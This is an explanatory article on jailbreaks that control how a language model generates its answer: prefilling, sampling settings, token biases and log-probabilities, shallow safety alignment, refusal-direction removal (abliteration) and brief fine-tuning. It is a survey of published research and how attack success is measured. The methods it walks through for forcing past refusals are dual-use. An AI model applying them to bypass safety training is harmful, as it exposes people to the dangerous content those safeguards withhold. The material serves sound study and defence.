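# Jailbreaks that work by controlling how a language model's answer is generated: prefilling, decoding settings and token probabilities

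## What does a user control when a language model writes an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then adds one piece and repeats. Chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a harmful answer despite that training. In the best-known jailbreaks, the attacker changes the request by rewording it, hiding it in a story or translating it into a little-used language.

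Other jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and control part of how the answer is written. The attacker supplies the answer's opening words, changes the settings for picking the next word, or raises or lowers the probabilities of particular words. Whether an attacker can do this depends mostly on where the model runs. Anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and run it on their own hardware, where they control every step of the writing. A closed model, such as Claude, runs on the servers of its developer or a partner company, and that company chooses which controls to offer.

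### From a message to an answer

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the words and parts of words that it reads and produces one at a time. Software called the chat template builds this sequence from the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, describes the procedure. The template gives every message a role (system for the operator's standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model) and puts special tokens at the boundaries between messages. It ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn and puts no text after it. The model continues from there until it produces the token that ends the turn.

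Someone typing into a chat window fills in one slot of that sequence. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), an early paper on attacking chat models, assumed that an attacker can write anything in the message but cannot change the special tokens or the earlier turns. The application around the model imposes this limit. Someone who assembles the sequence directly can also put text into the assistant's empty turn.

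Each pass of the writing loop starts with the model giving every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the formula is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model.

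Temperature changes the probability of each possible next token. Suppose the answer to a harmful request could open with only three tokens: one that begins a refusal (logit 2), one that begins a question back to the user (logit 1), and one that begins a compliant answer (logit 0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of the compliant opening drops to about 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 19% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

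Two further settings cut off the unlikely end of the list before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p because the unlikely end holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn often enough to spoil the text. A fixed $k$ works poorly because the number of reasonable next words varies from one to hundreds. In the toy case, setting $k$ to 2 or $p$ to 0.9 would remove the compliant opening and leave the refusal at 73%. Temperature, top-k and top-p are called the sampling settings.

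*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes generation as a loop. At step $t$, the model draws a token from $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer tokens so far. This distribution doesn't depend on who wrote those tokens. If an attacker fixes the first $k$ of them as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the model draws the next one from $P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$, as if it had written the opening itself. This attack, called prefilling, is a special case of forced decoding, in which the attacker fixes or steers chosen tokens anywhere in the answer.

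### What training adds to the loop

After its first training stage, on huge amounts of text, a model only extends patterns. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may well continue with a list of similar questions. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses so that it answers. Next, reinforcement learning from human feedback scores whole responses against each other according to human preferences, which also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid. An early use of this method was to make models harmless as well as helpful.

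According to Struppek and colleagues, safety training makes a model put high probability on refusal tokens directly after a harmful request. The model is therefore very likely to refuse, but some probability usually remains on other openings. Researchers use the term "shallow safety alignment" when the training has changed the model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens.

Since late 2024, many models have also had a reasoning stage, in which the model writes text before its final answer, usually between special tokens that mark the start and end of the reasoning. Developers train this stage largely by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. The final answer depends on the reasoning text, as every token depends on the ones before it. The reasoning may lead the model to refuse, but an attacker who controls the generation can write their own text into this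 stage or skip it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classified the kinds of access an outside auditor might get. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it samples. White-box access gives full access, including the weights, internal activations, gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune. Definitions vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, which the 2024 paper does not.

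These schemes suit auditors, who mostly want to see more. For the jailbreaks discussed here, what a user can write matters at least as much as what a user can see, so a more detailed scale of access levels is more useful.

| Level of access | What the user controls | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The text of their own messages | Rewording the request and asking again |
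| API with sampling settings | Temperature, top-k or top-p as well | Automated repetition, with more or less variety in the draws |
| API with prefills, token biases or schemas, or one that returns log-probabilities | The answer's opening, the scores of chosen tokens or the permitted format; sometimes a view of the probabilities | Steering the answer past the usual point of refusal, or a numerical signal to guide a search for better prompts |
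| Full control of generation on one's own machine | Every token, logit and setting, the template and the reasoning stage | Forced decoding anywhere, search by gradients, no filters and no one watching |
| Editing or retraining the weights | The parameters themselves | Removing the tendency to refuse altogether, or adding harmful skills |

An API is the interface through which other programs call a model. The controls on the third row act on the same loop as temperature. A token bias is a number added to a token's logit before softmax. In the toy case above, adding 3 to the logit of the compliant opening raises its probability from 9% to about 67%. A schema specifies the format of an answer, and many developers use one to get machine-readable output. The program enforces it by constrained decoding, which rules out every token that does not fit the format, whatever its probability. A log-probability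 is the logarithm of a token's probability. Reading it does not change the answer, but an attacker can use it to see whether the last change to a prompt made a compliant opening slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses.

Anyone with a model's weights has both of the last two levels. These levels have separate rows because controlling the generation takes very little code and no training, and leaves the model as its developer released it. Some providers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, so the order of the rows is not strict.

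Users gain the most control when they run a model on their own machine, and only part of that gain is control over the generation loop. The operator of a closed model usually filters both requests and answers, and can monitor accounts for misuse and close them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish such filters alongside an open-weight model, but any user can trivially switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about controls on inputs and outputs generally. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, likewise said "those safeguards are gone" with an open-weight model, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

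A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

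All this complicates comparisons between closed and open-weight models. An outsider who tests a closed model through its API cannot tell the model's behavior apart from the effects of the filters around it, as Casper and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper on audits. A low score therefore reflects the whole service, whereas the score of an open-weight model run locally reflects only the model.

### How researchers count a success

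The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate is a share of requests, not of attacks. A study can also make success on a request easier or harder without changing the model.

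A model's score depends first on the set of requests used to test it. Struppek and colleagues mainly used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that centre on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Other sets include requests that are less clearly harmful. One of the 160 requests in a set that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Answering the harmless requests still raises a model's score.

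Judges vary even more. The simplest is keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Others are classifiers trained on human preferences, or a second language model that follows written scoring instructions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with one judge of each type. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language-model judge. Of 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but is useless to an attacker. The language-model judge was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, an attack that nests the request in science fiction. It counted 37.3%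 of the results as successes, while the classifier counted none. The team could not say which judge was right because it had no independent labels for each answer.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) did have human labels, on two datasets, and compared six automated judges against them. JADES agreed best with people, and StrongREJECT and HarmBench also did consistently well. Even a decent judge can distort a comparison, however, if its mistakes fall unevenly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

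$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take two systems with a true rate of 50% each. If the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the first system, that system scores 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, that one scores 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both.

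The user also controls the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the effect harder to see. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 requests to Llama 2 under 49 different sampling configurations. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to produce successes over 49 tries.

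The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a method that rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points. When they allowed each method at most five answers per request, which gave DeepInception more tries than before and the rewriting method fewer, the rewriting method trailed DeepInception by 50 points.

A study with several methods can report the best single one or count a request as broken if any of them worked. For example, one might test ten requests with three methods, giving each method five tries per request. Method A gets a harmful answer on requests 1 to 5, but on the first try only for 1 and 2. Method B succeeds on 4 to 7 and method C on 7 to 9. Request 10 produces only rambling, which keyword matching counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. The attack success rate is then 20% for one try with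 method A, 50% for the best single method, 90% for any method, and 100% for any method under keyword matching.

In Nguyen and colleagues' baseline run, which used 50 unmodified harmful requests, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0% according to all three judges. When they collected 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally, the rate was 50% according to the language-model judge and 100% under keyword matching. They interpret this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of unsafe answers. Some of those answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of danger.

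Struppek and colleagues designed their study of prefilling to avoid several of these traps. They tried 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, and reported the success rate of the best single kind and the rate at which at least one of the 115 prefills succeeded. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness, and the headline figures use the lower of two judges' scores. Neither judge saw the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count against the model. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

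That last step matters because each extra try gives a judge another chance to make an error. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, it would mark about 69% of requests as broken after 115 harmless answers to each. Taking the lower of two scores helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. But the judges have as many chances to err on the runs without a prefill, so the difference between the rates with and without a prefill is more informative than either rate alone.

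## Why do the first few words decide whether a model refuses?

Chat models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight chat models 330 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers, and Google's Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers argued that safety training works mostly by making these openings very likely after a harmful request, and that the rest of the refusal follows because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. They called this "shallow safety alignment", and later explanations of why prefilling works build on the idea.

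To test the idea, they compared each chat model with its base model, the same model after only the first training stage.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Base models answer most harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as harmful. They then began the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal and let the models write the rest.

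| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any forced opening, the chat versions of Llama and Gemma scored 0% and 2.1%. A forced opening of five or six words brought the base Llama model to within about two points of its chat version and made the base Gemma model look slightly safer than its chat version. The base models had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to do the thing anyway.

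Every request in that test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) used a forced refusal opening on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for its own method. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the paper's judge scored 99.0% of the responses as correct. But the model also refused 29.0% of the harmless requests in one set, up from 10.0%, and 23.7% in another, up from 11.0%. Refusals of harmless requests rise because the opening is forced on every request. This evidence suggests that safety training mostly adds the ability to pick which requests should get a refusal opening.

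### Where training changed the probabilities

If Qi and colleagues are right, a chat model and its base model should differ most at the start of an answer. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the next-token probabilities $P$ of the chat model and $Q$ of the base model, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

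The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the first token can only be one that begins a refusal or one that begins a compliant answer. If the chat model gives these 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 1.14 (with natural logarithms). If, twenty tokens later, the chat model gives two possible tokens 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005.

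The chat models wouldn't write the harmful answers needed for the comparison, so the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 requests. They then fed each answer to the chat model and the base model one token at a time and compared their probabilities for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 further on.

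The measure registers any difference between two models, including differences of style. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. So a high divergence late in an answer doesn't prove that a model is safe there.

Safety training can still affect a model's predictions well past the first few words, though how much varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely safety training made each token of a set of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the paper's baseline training lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3. Assuming natural logarithms, an unsafe token there was typically about 27 times less likely than before training. Presenting the training examples in a different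 order increased the average reduction to 9.0.

### What happens after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, giving the chat models the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer and letting them continue. As $k$ grew, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty.

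Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from the first five tokens, and the next thirty-five add only 15 percentage points, bringing the success rate to 57%. Since only the judge's top score counted as a success, the other 43% may include weak or partial answers as well as refusals. The researchers left out the system prompt in these runs because doing so generally helps the attack, so the figures apply to a model with no standing instructions to be careful.

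A toy model shows why this can coexist with near-perfect scores in ordinary testing. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and those answers are always safe. In the remaining 1% of cases it goes on to complete a harmful answer 60% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.006$$

and 0.6% of answers are harmful in normal use. An attacker who writes a compliant opening removes the first factor, and the rate becomes 60%. If the developer now trains the model to open with a refusal 99.9% of the time, harmful answers in normal use fall tenfold, to 0.06%, while the rate under a forced opening is still 60%. Someone who tests the model only by sending it requests would see a large improvement in safety.

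The 60% is also an average over the non-refusing openings the model would produce by itself. Attackers can choose openings that work better than average.

According to Qi and colleagues, the same weakness explains several seemingly unrelated attacks. Sampling many answers at unusual settings works because one of them eventually doesn't open with a refusal. In the toy model, 100 independent answers to a request would have about a 45% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Other attacks add a string of odd-looking characters to the end of a request. A program optimises the string to make an agreeing first phrase as likely as possible. It doesn't need to optimise for the harmful content, because the model produces that after an agreeing opening.

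### Six steps of fine-tuning

If a model's safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few words of its answer, a little retraining that changes those words should also undo it.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. Each step of fine-tuning adjusted the model's weights slightly, based on a batch of 64 examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

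They then examined each token position in the answer. The training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a very unlikely token produces a large loss and usually a large correction. A chat model gives almost no probability to a harmful opening, so the loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens. The model's probabilities also moved furthest from their original values there.

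Fine-tuning on harmless data did some of the same damage. Ten steps on a dataset of database queries raised the success rate from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten steps on a dataset of conversation summaries raised it to 22.1%. More than 600 steps raised these figures only to 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the loss of safety came in the first ten steps. The researchers guess that chat models also learn to start harmless answers with stock phrases, such as "I'd be happy to help". The new datasets go straight to the answer. Training the model out of these phrases takes large updates at the opening tokens, which may also disturb the refusal phrases at the same positions.

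So far, the evidence shows only a correlation between where the changes happen and when safety fails. A further experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers changed the fine-tuning procedure so that it strongly penalised drift from the original model over the first five tokens and only weakly penalised it afterwards. After training on the same 100 harmful pairs, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the weak penalty at every position gave 86.2%. Protecting the first five tokens was enough to keep most of the safety behaviour, although part of the effect depended on starting the training gently, without which the rate was 29.1%.

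### Why training leaves the rest of the answer alone

Developers train on whole responses, but the training mostly affects the first few words. Qi and colleagues offer a simple explanation for each of the two main kinds of training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. People who write example refusals refuse at the start. They don't write half a set of instructions for a weapon and then decline to continue, so the training data has no examples of a response that begins to comply and then refuses.

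Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the model on responses it wrote itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise. Out of 1,000 answers from the toy model, 990 are refusals, four are harmless for some other reason and six are harmful. Training can eliminate those six by making the refusal opening more reliable. Even fewer answers then start without a refusal, so training corrects the later part of the answer even less.

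The preference data used in this kind of training may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the responses in such datasets at various points and trained models on what was left. They found that the signal separating preferred responses from the others is often in the early tokens.

Three groups have since tried to derive the effect from how training works. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers a training objective that lowers expected harm while keeping the model close to its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the training signal decomposes by position:

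$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The term for position $t$ measures how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm. If the first few tokens settle whether the answer will be harmful, later choices don't affect the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and training doesn't adjust the model's choices at those positions. Young calls the point where the harm is settled the harm horizon, and concludes that more data or better optimisation can't produce deep alignment under the standard objective.

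That conclusion depends heavily on the opening fully determining whether the answer is harmful. In the toy model it doesn't, since 40% of the answers that escape the refusal turn out harmless. Young's own measure, the variance in $h_t$ that each position contributes, attributes about 60% of the total to the opening and 40% to later tokens. The results of Qi and colleagues look more like the toy model than the theorem, because forty harmful tokens led to a harmful answer only 57% of the time. Young's analysis also treats the parameters for each position as separate, but a real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can affect later tokens. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect weak correction late in an answer, though it doesn't prove that there is none.

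In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a base model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has taken. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how much probability the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training has less to correct.

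They turn this into a theorem by assuming that the model is nearly certain of every later token. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. The team reasonably argues that probabilities around 50% are high for open-ended text, but at that level the gradient is still 0.5, half its maximum. The measurements support the mechanism but, as the team acknowledges, fall well short of the theorem's assumption. *ConfPO* (2025) independently supports the general idea. It found that training on preference data only at the tokens the model was unsure about worked better than training on all of them.

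Bach and colleagues attribute the importance of the first few words to the structure of the sequence. An early token influences the prediction of every token after it, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction, so early positions receive stronger updates.

These explanations can all be true at once, and each is a reason for training data to include answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this, with considerable success against forced openings.

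### Can a refusal be undone later?

The toy model assumes that an answer which starts as a refusal stays one. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) formalises the same assumption. It describes generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and treats refusal as an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves. It then examines how much training is needed to make a refusal state at a given depth in the answer nearly absorbing. In its example, the model starts with a 70% chance of staying in a refusal at each step of generation, and 65 training steps raise this to at least 99%.

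The example has two states, whereas a Markov chain for a real language model needs a state for every possible context. Its update rule can also push probabilities above 1, so they are rescaled. It is therefore hard to draw conclusions about actual training runs from the 65 steps. Another result in the paper, that several models working together can make up for shallow alignment in each, relies on the same framework.

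Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it fails. They let the model refuse for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and had the model continue. More than 75% of these attempts on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT produced harmful answers, and longer insertions generally succeeded more often. Even ten inserted tokens could turn a long refusal into a harmful answer.

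This changes how to read the original finding. The opening matters so much in ordinary use because that is where the model normally takes one path or the other. An attacker who can force tokens anywhere isn't limited to that point. Prefilling is then the simplest case of a wider weakness, in which the model tends to continue whatever text it has most recently been given. (A forced opening of 20 to 40 tokens worked 56% to 57% of the time on the same Llama model in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, so the two papers' absolute rates shouldn't be compared too closely.)

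### Refusal inside the network

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one pattern in these numbers controls whether a chat model refuses.

The method is short enough to write down. In the version that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, one averages the activations over requests that the model refuses, averages them again over requests it answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a vector $r$, the refusal direction. With $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length one, removing the direction from an activation $h$ means computing

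$$\tilde h = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that points along $r$ and keeps everything else. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\hat r$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

The 2024 team removed the direction at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The chat models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now they often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. People who have the weights can make the removal permanent, an edit known as abliteration.

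This finding is compatible with the shallow-alignment account, which concerns where in the text safety training has its effect, rather than which internal signal carries it. The model may well use the refusal direction to make a refusal opening likely. Because the researchers removed the direction at all tokens at once, their experiment can't show whether it matters mainly at the start of an answer or throughout. If refusal needed the direction only around the first token, that would support Qi and colleagues' account. If removing it halfway through an answer also changed the outcome, the opening words would only partly explain whether a model refuses.

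*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models refused fewer harmful requests without the special tokens that the chat template puts between the request and the answer. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B. Refusal therefore depends partly on the tokens immediately before the answer, which fits the idea that training has tied refusal to the first words of the answer.

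The same researchers found that at the end of the request, the model's activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the template tokens after it, they group by whether the model will refuse. These groupings don't always match. In a test the team designed to separate the two, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that a jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

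If that also holds under prefilling, a model that continues a harmful opening may still represent what the request is, without that information affecting the next token. That would help explain why fairly small amounts of extra training can teach a model to stop partway and refuse, since the training would only have to connect an existing signal to a response the model can already produce. This is a conjecture, because the 2025 experiments didn't test forced openings.

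The single direction turned out to be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each. Pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which more refusals came with more needless ones. Removing directions left several components of refusal in place.

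Studies of smaller parts of the network have also found that refusal depends on a few components. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), one group traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and another found that a single neuron was enough to get past the safeguards. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding a local component that controls some refusals in some models doesn't show that safety as a whole is controlled locally, or that safety training left the model's reasoning unchanged.

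### Does the account still fit newer models?

Qi and colleagues studied models released in 2023 and 2024, but researchers in 2026 still treat shallow alignment as the normal case. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as "known to be shallow" and tries to make use of the early decision. Its models first write an assessment of the conversation and a decision, then base the reply on them. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply could become either safer or less safe. The start of the output therefore still controls the rest, though it is no longer a stock refusal phrase. Someone who controls the generation could presumably write the decision too.

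Reasoning models are a more complicated case, because their first tokens belong to the reasoning stage and the final answer may start thousands of tokens later. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measured the KL divergence from the base model along the reasoning. The divergence was low or fell steadily in models trained with STAR-1 or SafeChain, two published kinds of safety training for reasoning models, and stayed higher with the paper's own method. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) likewise reports that its training method produces a high and lasting divergence on harmful requests and a low one on general requests.

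These results show that depth isn't fixed by the architecture. But each team that measured depth was also proposing a deeper method, so it had an interest in the baseline looking shallow. A high divergence also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, for the reasons already given.

Longer reasoning can also make alignment failures more common, even when nobody forces the model's opening words. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), the failure rate for Qwen3-8B, on the paper's own measure, rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% at a reasoning length of 4,096. For the larger Qwen3-14B it rose from 3.1% to 5.4%. An explanation based only on the first few tokens doesn't predict this increase, but a gradual drift back towards the base model, as in the STAR-1 and SafeChain measurements, might.

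The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. Comparing probabilities token by token requires access to both the finished model and its base version, which developers of closed models don't give outsiders. On those models, outsiders can only set the first words of an answer, where the service allows it, and see whether the model continues.

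## How well does prefilling work on current open-weight models?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the beginning of its answers, so researchers can test prefilling on it without the developer's permission.

The attacker forces the first $k$ tokens of the answer and the model generates the rest, with the request and the weights unchanged. Some openings lead to a harmful answer much more often than others, so reported success rates depend heavily on which openings the researchers tried.

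### Early tests on small models

According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and colleagues first showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, and called the technique a priming attack. Later, one group used a second language model to improve the prefills, and another began the answer with harmless content before moving to the harmful part. Most of these studies covered only a few models and a few prefills.

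Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tested how much a prefill's exact wording matters, using 100 requests from AdvBench and three open-weight models of similar size (Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B). For each request, a program produced three prefills that named the topic and differed mainly in formatting. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the answers. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

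At least one of the three prefills got a harmful answer from Gemma on 22% of the requests, from Llama on 90% and from Qwen on 99%. On Qwen, the standard prefill worked 61% of the time, and a trivial change in its formatting raised that to 98%. On Llama, no single prefill worked more than 77% of the time, so some requests must have failed with one prefill and succeeded with another. Qwen also refused most reliably when asked directly, so a model's refusal rate on direct requests is a poor guide to how it behaves once someone else has started its answer.

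The researchers suggest that models may resist openings unlike their own style. Even when a request is harmless, none of the three models naturally begins its answer with the agreeing phrase that most papers on these attacks use.

Another reason Gemma resisted was that it often continued the agreeing opening for a line and then broke off to refuse, sometimes incoherently. The other two models did this less often.

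The second half of the study supports this. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used an optimiser to find strings that, when placed inside the answer, made the model likely to agree in its next words. They scored each string by its loss, which falls as the agreeing words become more likely. On Llama, a string with a loss of 1.45 succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, and one with a loss of 0.55 succeeded on 71. Strings for Gemma reached a loss between 0.5 and 0.55 but succeeded on fewer than half as many requests as the better Llama string. Gemma was about as likely to start by agreeing, but less likely to go on to fulfil the request. They have no definitive explanation for the difference.

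Simple prefills also take much less computing time than an older attack, which optimises a separate string to add to each request. All the prefill experiments together took about 7 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. The older attack took about 64 hours and had success rates up to 82 percentage points lower. That gap is probably overstated, because the researchers' version of the older attack scored at the low end of the published results, which range from 23.7% to 88% for one Llama 2 model. The optimised strings inside the answer beat the simple prefills only on Gemma, where the best of them reached 31%.

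### Fifty models and 115 prefills per request

These three models are small, and Struppek and two colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, considered some of the models tested in this line of work outdated. Their own study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covered 50 models from six providers. The models include Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

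The attack needed little skill or labour. For 20 of the 23 kinds of prefill, the researchers gave a publicly available model the request, one example and instructions, and had it write five versions. Someone else had already removed this model's tendency to refuse. For the other three kinds, a short program scrambled or disguised prefills from the first 20. This produced 115 prefills for each of the 179 ClearHarm requests.

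The two judges were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, which rated from 0 to 5 how helpful an answer was for the harmful purpose, and Qwen3Guard 8B, which classified the answer as harmful or not. An attack counted as a success only if the answer scored at least 4 and was classified as harmful.

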